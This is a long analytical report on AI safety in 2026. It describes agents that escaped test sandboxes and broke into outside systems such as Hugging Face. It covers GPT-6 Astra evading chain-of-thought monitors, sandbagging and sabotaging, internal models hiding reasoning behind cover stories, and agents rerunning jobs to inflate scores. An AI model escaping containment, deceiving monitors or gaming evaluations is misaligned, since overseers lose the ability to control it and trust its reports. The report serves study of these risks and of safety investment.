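A charge of negligence requires showing that a reasonably careful developer would have acted differently, not just that the outcome was bad. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the technical report as an admission by OpenAI that it missed some warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a firm that advises security teams, finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

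In OpenAI's defence, its staff shut the service down within hours on 5 July, closed the route they knew about and told the supplier the next day. The industry had no agreed standard for containing such tests, and even Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, was running some with unrestricted internet access. But carelessness across the industry doesn't excuse OpenAI, which knew more than its rivals because by July it had direct evidence that its own agents were escaping.

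OpenAI concedes much of this. Its blog post states that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, has almost the same sentence, but with "could" in place of "should". The blog post's timeline of 16 events omits the 27 June decision to let the run continue. Both companies have been unusually open, and most of the evidence against them comes from their own publications. But their accounts are more reliable on what the agents did than on who decided what, and Anthropic's July report shows how far a first account can err in the company's favour.

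The critics have the better case on the central point. The July intrusion depended on new flaws and surprising cooperation among agents, but also on the company restarting the test after staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet. Two staff members with the right information and the authority to stop the run might have prevented the intrusion.

OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, they seem to have needed a reason to pause it. Whether the new rule would have worked that day depends on how severe someone had judged the alert to be, since it appeared to concern only some unusual network scanning.

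### Incidents nobody has looked for

These cases are a poor guide to how often agents reach outside systems during tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but in Anthropic's cases, the two victims that could be contacted had noticed nothing. Anthropic looked for incidents only because of OpenAI's announcement, which followed an alert on OpenAI's own network. A developer may have reported no incidents because its sandboxes are better or because it hasn't looked.

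Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That count is incomplete, because the search left out a batch of records containing another break-in. The second search was far larger and found the same four incidents again. This is weaker evidence that few remain than it would normally be, because both searches relied on Claude to read the records. If Claude tends to accept another Claude's claim that a target is simulated, both searches could have missed the same cases.

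The problem has also occurred outside the developers' own tests, as AISI reported an incident during its testing of Mythos 5. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the July attack had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the investigators' remit did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR's agreement with Anthropic is much broader, giving it at least eight weeks, records from outside the period of the incidents, and access to staff who may share confidential information. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is a separate study, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

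Ranking developers by their number of reported incidents would penalise those that searched hardest for them. A fair comparison would need the same search at every developer, with outsiders choosing which records to read.

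## Underinvestment in safety research

OpenAI had not extended its automatic monitors to the hacking tests from which its agents escaped. Extending them would have taken engineers and chips away from other work. All safety research competes for resources in this way, and critics have long complained that developers prioritise other work.

"Too little" safety research can mean less than the company promised, less than the danger requires, or less than society would want, given that outsiders bear most of the harm from an accident. A developer that promises $2 billion and spends all of it has kept its promise, but may still leave a risk that few outsiders would accept. Sometimes the research takes years however many people work on it, so no budget would be large enough and the only remedy is to build the dangerous model later.

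### What counts as safety spending

Anthropic has published one of the few official figures on investment in safety research. Between 13 and 20 July 2026, it devoted 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This work included alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluations. The safety share was twice as high, at 12%, for the research computing that AI agents directed.

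The period was also short, and it ended three days before Anthropic stopped its hacking tests so it could search for break-ins, so the share may have changed since. Anthropic adds in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its figures would shift if developers coordinated on the pace of their work.

The result also depends on the total it is measured against. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers regularly publish how they use their chips, and give a hypothetical example. The company uses 64% of its computing power for research that improves capability and 4% for research that barely affects it. Another 4% runs the filters that check customers' requests for misuse, and nearly all the rest serves customers or sits idle. If the low-capability research is all safety work, the company can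 say that safety gets 4% of its computing power, about 6% of its research computing, or 8% of the total with the filters included.

Broader definitions of safety research give much larger numbers. Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it less likely to insult people or explain how to build a bomb, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes this as a current technique for alignment. The same training also makes a chatbot pleasant enough to sell. A company will appear to invest much more in safety if it counts all of this training than if it counts only research into controlling future, much more capable systems. Some work is hard to classify under any definition, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment, which made a model more harmful to learn whether its release was safe.

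Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training the largest models. Measuring investment by computing power can therefore understate safety work. Counting staff avoids this problem, because a researcher who studies a small model all year counts as much as one who uses thousands of chips. But whoever does the counting must decide whether to include security engineers, content moderators and lawyers. Headcounts also become less informative as AI agents do more of the research.

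A total for safety spending can include both staff and chips, but it depends on whether accountants value a chip at what the company paid for it or at what a customer would have paid to use it. A safety budget also leaves out the cost of delay. If a company holds back a finished model for two months while a few people test it, it may lose far more in sales than it pays the testers.

Published safety papers are easy to count, but the count misses work that a company keeps to itself. A company may publish several papers on a minor technique and none on a monitor that stops an agent from leaving its sandbox. A paper also doesn't show whether the company uses the result.

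### A worked example

Economists would expect a company to spend too little on safety if other people bear most of the cost of an accident.

An accident would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening without safety research. Spending $x billion on research multiplies that chance by e⁻ˣ, where e is about 2.718. The first billion cuts the chance from 1% to about 0.37%, and the second cuts it to about 0.14%.

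With no research, the expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. Society wants to minimise the cost of the research plus the expected loss that remains, which in billions of dollars is

x + 100e⁻ˣ.

More spending is worthwhile as long as an extra dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. That stops being true when 100e⁻ˣ = 1, so the best amount is x = ln 100, or about $4.6 billion.

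The company bears only 2% of the loss, through damages, lost customers and a fall in its value. It therefore minimises x + 2e⁻ˣ and stops spending when 2e⁻ˣ = 1, which gives x = ln 2, or about $0.7 billion.

| | Company's choice | Society's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety research | $0.7 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Remaining chance of the accident | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss to everyone | $50 billion | $1 billion |
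| Spending plus expected loss | $50.7 billion | $5.6 billion |

Another $3.9 billion of research would prevent $49 billion in expected losses, but the company would receive only 2% of that benefit, or about $1 billion. Its managers may understand the danger and still decide against the extra research because it would cost the company more than it would gain.

### How realistic are the premises?

Stricter liability would make the company bear more of the loss. If it had to pay for half of the damage, it would spend $3.9 billion on safety. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a share buyback valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about 8.5% of the $10 trillion loss. A company that stood to lose only its entire value would spend about $2.1 billion, less than half of what society would want. Liability is an even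 weaker deterrent to the worst accidents, because there might be no working courts left to enforce it.

Reputation gives a company a stronger reason to prevent small, visible failures than to prevent rare disasters. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, newspapers may report it the next day, but a company can neglect a one-in-a-hundred risk of disaster for years without customers noticing.

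Customers pay for reliable models, so some safety research earns money. Suppose every dollar spent on it brings back 50 cents because the model is more useful. The company's spending then doubles to $1.4 billion. Society's preferred amount also rises, to $5.3 billion, because a more useful model benefits society too. The shortfall is still $3.9 billion. Customers also have reason to fund only some kinds of safety research. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't invent figures, but has little reason to pay for research into whether a developer's unreleased models might sabotage that developer's code.

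Safety research can also help rivals. If five developers ran the same risk, shared all their findings and each bore 2% of the loss from its own accident, a dollar spent by any of them would protect all five. The best total for society would be about $6.2 billion, but the developers would spend only $0.7 billion between them, since each could benefit from the others' research without paying for it. The shortfall would be smaller if a disaster at one company led governments to restrict the others. If each developer lost as much from a rival's accident as from its own, they would spend $2.3 billion in total.

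Delaying a release may cost more than the safety research itself. ETV Bharat put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $40 billion in August 2026, or $3.3 billion a month. If postponing a new model by one month cost the company a fifth of that month's revenue, it would lose almost $0.7 billion, as much as the example company's whole safety budget. Some of those sales would only come later, but others would go to a competitor.

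The least certain premise is how much risk a billion dollars of research removes. If the same reduction took ten times as much money, society would want to spend about $23 billion, while the company would spend nothing because even its first dollar would save it only 20 cents. If a billion dollars removed less than about 1% of the risk, research would not be worth the money even for society, and it would be more sensible not to build the model, or to build it much later. Nobody has measured how much research spending reduces the risk of catastrophic accidents, so the example shows why a company might spend too little but not how large the real shortfall is.

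The example also assumes that the company cares only about money. Many people at frontier developers say they joined to make AI safe, and some of them have enough power to spend more on safety than profit alone would justify.

### The promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team aimed to find out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

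OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so this amount would shrink as a share of its total as the company grew. It promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team alone, and expected many teams to contribute. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

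About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. They said that its quarterly budgets fell far short of that and that OpenAI routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

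The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said a lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its wider research. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including co-founder John Schulman.

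Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike in a reply on X. They agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, but put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Their position does not explain why OpenAI promised 20% to the other approach. But it reflects a real disagreement about research as well as a defence of the company, because tests on existing models can find faults that theory would miss.

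Five sources said the team's shortage of chips grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence once Altman returned. But another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If the five are right, the safety budget depended partly on one senior person's standing in the company.

The accounts of what the team received are fairly strong evidence, because several people gave them independently of Leike, who had publicly complained of the same shortage. However, all the sources were anonymous, and some may have resented how the company had treated them. The reported 1% to 2% does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since under one possible schedule the team would have received most of the compute in the fourth year. But OpenAI closed the team in the first year and does not seem to have published any other plan for reaching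 20%.

The refused requests for chips are probably better evidence of underinvestment than the share of chips that safety researchers received, since a low share may mean only that they didn't need many. When researchers describe experiments they couldn't run because managers refused their requests, some useful work has probably gone undone. OpenAI may still have had better uses for the chips, and outsiders would need to see the rejected proposals to judge.

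### Teams merged, split and enlarged

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff again in 2026. Stan's (2026) *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* summarises a Wired report that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, who would hold the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

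In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. The team judged whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the company had not disbanded the team and that leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and Constantin concedes that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing her article.

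Both sides agree that OpenAI gave different senior people responsibility for different dangers, but they disagree about whether what remains is a team. Constantin found no sign that anybody had lost a job, so the reorganisation is poor evidence of a cut in spending. She is concerned that no single team now has an overview of all the dangers. The July attack involved both hacking and the behaviour of an unreleased research model, so specialists in either field could have missed part of the danger. Jain may be able to combine their findings, since they all report to her.

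There is a case for putting safety staff inside research departments. Researchers who work beside the people training a model hear about problems sooner and can more easily get their methods into the product. After OpenAI's Superalignment team closed, Holmes took the idea seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, although he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A research chief under pressure to finish the next model may be reluctant to give safety staff more chips or let them delay it, which is why Barkett and colleagues want separate reporting lines for safety staff.

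Departures are hard to interpret as well, because safety staff may have left as part of a wider turnover. Chloe Bakalar, OpenAI's ethics chief, and Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, left at around the same time as Heidecke, but ETV Bharat also lists departures on the commercial side, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer.

Developers also moved resources towards safety in 2026. In August Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Later in the year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was reassigning 100 more, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*. He called this a substantial fraction of its technical staff. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six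 weeks and committed to waiting 14 days before using new models to help build their successors.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in September that the company had shifted 5% to 10% of its computing power from training new models to safety work. If OpenAI has at least four times as much computing power as in July 2023, which seems very likely, 5% of today's total is at least 20% of what it had then. OpenAI may therefore now be devoting computing power to safety at a rate comparable to its old promise, although the "safety work" Chen described probably covers more than controlling superhuman systems.

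These moves count against the claim that developers always sacrifice safety to speed. Privacy and reliability work is valuable, but much of it improves ordinary product quality and would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Security engineers do reduce the danger by making the weights harder to steal, though few people would call their work safety research. The transfers are also weak evidence of how much the transferred engineers will achieve, since a good product engineer may need months to become useful in a new field.

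Most of the transfers also followed the break-ins of 2026. A company that cared only about its own losses would react the same way. If the company in the worked example raised its estimate of the accident's probability from 1% to 5%, it would increase its spending from $0.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Society's preferred amount would rise to $6.2 billion, so the shortfall would not change. More spending after an incident therefore shows that managers have noticed the danger, but not that they have started to count the harm to outsiders.

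Money may also not be the main limit on safety research. HeadTopics reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the industry's alignment work was already running at maximum speed. If he is right, more chips would help little until there are more trained people or better ideas. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this being true, but it would also explain why the companies have begun to delay models as well as increase budgets.

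### Setting a fixed share

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Applied to computing power, that share would be more than five times the 6% safety share that Anthropic reported for July 2026.

A rule that applied to every developer would ease the problem of competition. If the rule also specified the total, the period and the work that counted, it would be easier to check than OpenAI's promise.

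But the right amount depends on the danger and on what research can achieve, and a percentage of the budget is a crude guide to either. In the worked example, the best amount for society is $4.6 billion, whatever the company's total budget. A third of the budget would be too little for a developer that spends $6 billion on research and far too much for one that spends $60 billion and poses the same risk. The best argument for using a percentage is that larger budgets probably go with more dangerous models.

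*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes that companies commit 25% of their computing power to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capability index, and more after that. The strongest public model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The analogy is weak, since much of that money presumably pays for protections that engineers already know how to build, whereas AI developers are still looking for theirs.

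ptd assumes that every five points on the index double the danger, and admits that this is heavily simplified. Thirty-six more points would then make a model about 150 times as dangerous. The post puts the most damaging AI attack so far, on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. Multiplying that by 150 gives $450 billion to $900 billion, a range that includes the $700 billion the post gives for Chernobyl. The calculation makes the reasoning easy to criticise, which is useful, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of doubling.

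The proposal's timing conflicts with Gan's economic model. Gan imagines a developer that moves in 18 months from a model that can automate programming to one that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the developer devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger for the rest of the period, so under Gan's main assumptions safety research should get more computing power, relative to customers, near the beginning. ptd's threshold of 205 is just below the 210 one forecast gives for a model better than top experts, so most of Gan's 18-month period would be over before a developer reached it.

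Extra computing power for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers worsens their service but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new level of ability, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. Which source is better depends on what happens to the chips when the race to the final level ends. If the chips used for capability research can then serve customers immediately, delay hurts customers a lot, and Gan finds it better to take the computing power from customers now. If the chips can't easily be switched, capability research should contribute too.

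In Gan's main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of service. If the company does the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. In a less pessimistic version, it falls from 25% to 14%. Gan warns that these numbers come from judgements about risk and are not estimates of the real probability. They illustrate how much a moderate sacrifice could achieve if safety research works roughly as the model assumes. Gan also finds that, unless safety work also speeds up capability, a company loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well the research will work, which supports a simple rule over a complicated one.

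The main practical objection to a quota for safety research is that developers can meet it by relabelling existing work. A developer that must spend a third of its budget on safety can count its reliability tests, customer-support filters and instruction training as "safety" and reach the target without running any new experiments. Managers can do this without lying, because many of the labels are defensible. A quota for computing power also encourages waste, because if useful safety experiments need few chips, the easiest way to comply may be to run large experiments that serve no purpose.

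Dean and Larsen instead measure capability research. They count any work that improves capability, even if it also improves safety, so a company cannot reduce the figure by pointing to a safety benefit. In their example of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, and 51% goes to customers. The company can therefore earn money from the chips it takes away from capability research, so it has less reason to waste them.

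Companies could still relabel work in the opposite direction, presenting capability work as harmless. Dean and Larsen propose having outside auditors check each company's records, and publishing descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capability category. These projects would be chosen at random, in proportion to the computing power they use. A sample of 30 would miss every mislabelled project about once in 800 times if a fifth of that computing power were mislabelled, and about 21% of the time if a twentieth were. A company could also describe a sampled project misleadingly, so the auditors would need the underlying records.

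Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all computing power, the error would be larger than the 4% that goes to non-capability research in their example. Such an audit could confirm a large cut in capability research, but not a small increase in safety research. Their strict definition could also lead a company under a cap to drop a promising safety project only because it would make the model slightly more useful.

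## The gap between safety progress and capability progress

Dean and Larsen count research as capability work even when it also makes models safer, because much research does both. A company can therefore spend more on safety without narrowing the gap between safety and capability progress, since a method that makes today's model safer may also help the company build the next, more dangerous one sooner.

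Suppose a developer needs another 24 months of safety research before it can safely run a model that designs pathogens, and expects to have such a model in 30 months, which leaves six months to spare. A new training method saves four months of the safety research but brings the model forward by eight. The developer now needs 20 months and has 22, so its margin has shrunk to two months even though the method made its models safer.

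Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as technical improvement that disproportionately benefits a model's safety compared with its other properties. In the example, a method that saved four months of safety research and brought the model forward by one month would qualify, because the margin would grow from six months to nine.

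Training from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, is the best-known method that improves both safety and capability. It makes the model less harmful, but it also rewards competence because people prefer answers that are correct and well reasoned. Sales of the improved product then help pay for the next model.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

Companies often support safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ren and colleagues investigated how many of these benchmarks really measure capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

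They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every test to the same average and spread, so that no test would count for more because of its units. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores on which the models differ most. If model i has the rescaled score Bᵢⱼ on test j, and the analysis gives that test the weight wⱼ, the model's capability score is

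w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂.

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test with a similar correlation is hard to tell apart from a capability test. They treated anything below 40% as low.

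| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
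| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests largely tracked the models' general capability. More capable models did better on tests of moral knowledge and made fewer factual errors, but they also flattered users more and did better on tests of weapons knowledge. A developer could therefore report better scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA just by training a larger model, while the danger from misuse increased.

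The way researchers score a test can produce the same effect. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better, but Ren and colleagues found that it correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but by the formula Ren and colleagues use, they score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the more accurate model seems better calibrated. A measure of calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at only 20.1%.

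A problem can be important even if the correlation is high. Ren and colleagues take a high correlation as a sign that the problem will probably shrink as models improve, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that won't. Their method compares finished models, so it cannot show whether a particular technique made a model safer, more capable or both. To find that out, which matters for differential progress, researchers have to test the same model before and after applying the technique.

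### Later tests of the idea

These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, but newer work supports much of the finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Results on ethics tests again closely followed capability, while results on privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to get worse as capability rose. The pattern held in separate analyses of models from before and after October 2024.

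Desai and colleagues also found that tests meant to measure the same kind of safety, such as refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. Adjusting the scores for capability would not solve this problem. The format of a test sometimes predicted its results better than its subject did. A common score from BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Developers often report this score as their only measure of bias, so a model may appear less prejudiced because it reasons better.

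*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to treat any single correlation with caution. It examines R-Judge, a test in which a model decides whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Under one scoring method, R-Judge results had a correlation of 0.71 with results on a test of general knowledge. Under another, which counts only how often the model recognises safe records, the correlation was 0.16, but it had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. A program that answers "unsafe" every time also gets an official R-Judge score of 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

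In the same study, more knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks but were also more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour, found almost no relation between safety and general ability (a correlation of about 0.10). Together, the studies suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows tend to rise with capability, but scores on tests of what it chooses to do often don't. If so, greater capability alone will not make models behave better.

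### GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

Monitorability is how well people or tools can notice misbehaviour by following a model's reasoning and actions. Developers' automatic monitors often rely on a model's chain of thought, which is its written reasoning. Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo notes.

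OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this control, up from 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it deliberately did badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI's fuller report on the model, quoted in The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

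OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and it found no sign that Astra conceals messages in ordinary text. The company also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks.

OpenAI made all of these measurements of its own product, and the drop in flags may partly reflect monitors missing more misbehaviour. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI could test this by having people check what the model did in a sample of unflagged tasks, ignoring what it wrote about its reasons.

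Astra's design caused further concern. It uses a looped architecture, which sends information through the same parts of the model several times, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), the experts who objected feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. A design that made models more capable and harder to monitor would be the opposite of differential progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

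Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind its models' break-ins had become less common in successive models, and thinks better training is the reason. But its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. According to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026), more than two dozen sources told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and that these had been hard or impossible to control in internal tests.

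Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) relays two technical reasons from the Axios report. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Some internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some sources expected to solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

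The report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but not of how common each view is. Two dozen people are a small part of the workforce, and those most worried have the most reason to talk to a journalist. Their account of hidden reasoning fits OpenAI's findings on Astra but goes further, because OpenAI saw evasion mostly when it asked for evasion. No published measurements let outsiders check the stronger claim.

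Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dismissed the concerns. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has called such fears a distraction but also thinks laboratories should shut down if their models prove unsafe.

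### Can AI speed up safety research?

The best evidence that safety work could keep up with capability work is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and submitted it to a separate program for scoring.

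The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed. A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap, since (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each fault, and the total was zero if the model failed to improve on any one of them. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved results on a test that they had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

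Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which they proposed ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and refine their ideas, while each winning automated method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

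In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while Anthropic's full training closed 72% for the released model. This is encouraging because companies would need weaker models to help align stronger ones if people could no longer do it alone.

The experiment also tests differential progress more directly than a correlation can, because it compares the same model before and after training. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a clear drop in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following, but this check was lenient, since only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points counted. Every winning method made the small models somewhat worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. The safety gains therefore did not depend on making the models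 smarter, but a company might hesitate to adopt methods that make its product less useful.

Anthropic's own models carried out most of this study, including much of the grading and the search for cheating. That search flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had repeated a run to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the flagged attempts became a reported result. The search might have missed subtler cheating. Anthropic has released the software, so outsiders can repeat the experiment.

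The larger uncertainty is whether success on these ten faults extends to those that could cause a catastrophe. All ten already had good tests, and the agents could try a new idea every hour or so. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would slow every experiment, while capability research gets quicker feedback. Automation could then widen the gap. If it made safety research three times as fast and capability research five times as fast, the developer with 24 months of safety work and 30 months to do it would need eight months but have only six.

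### What the gap could mean

Capability and safety have no common unit, although people often say that capability is outpacing safety. Capability has at least a rough scale, because models that do well on tests of one skill tend to do well on tests of others. This often isn't true of safety tests, so an average of them depends heavily on which ones it includes. OpenAI found that Astra was much more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol but also harder to monitor, and there is no formula for deciding whether that makes it safer overall.

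Another option is to compare the time a developer takes to fix a known fault with the time between new models. A developer that finds ten serious faults a month and fixes eight will have 24 more unfixed faults after a year. Auditors could check the dates, but the measure leaves out faults that nobody has found. Anthropic's break-ins began in January 2026 and the company discovered them in July, so its measured repair time would omit the first six months. A company could also improve its score by searching less. Some repairs also don't last. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet within about a day of the tests restarting.

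Another possible measure is the share of a model's dangerous abilities that have adequate safeguards. Suppose a model has five such abilities and the company can control four. Its successor has ten, and the company can control six. The company has made progress on safety, but its coverage has fallen from 80% to 60%, and the number of uncontrolled abilities has risen from one to four. Coverage is more relevant to catastrophic risk than repair time is, but somebody has to decide what counts as a separate ability and which safeguards are adequate. A single uncontrolled ability may also be enough for a disaster, so companies that report the percentage should also list the abilities they can't control.

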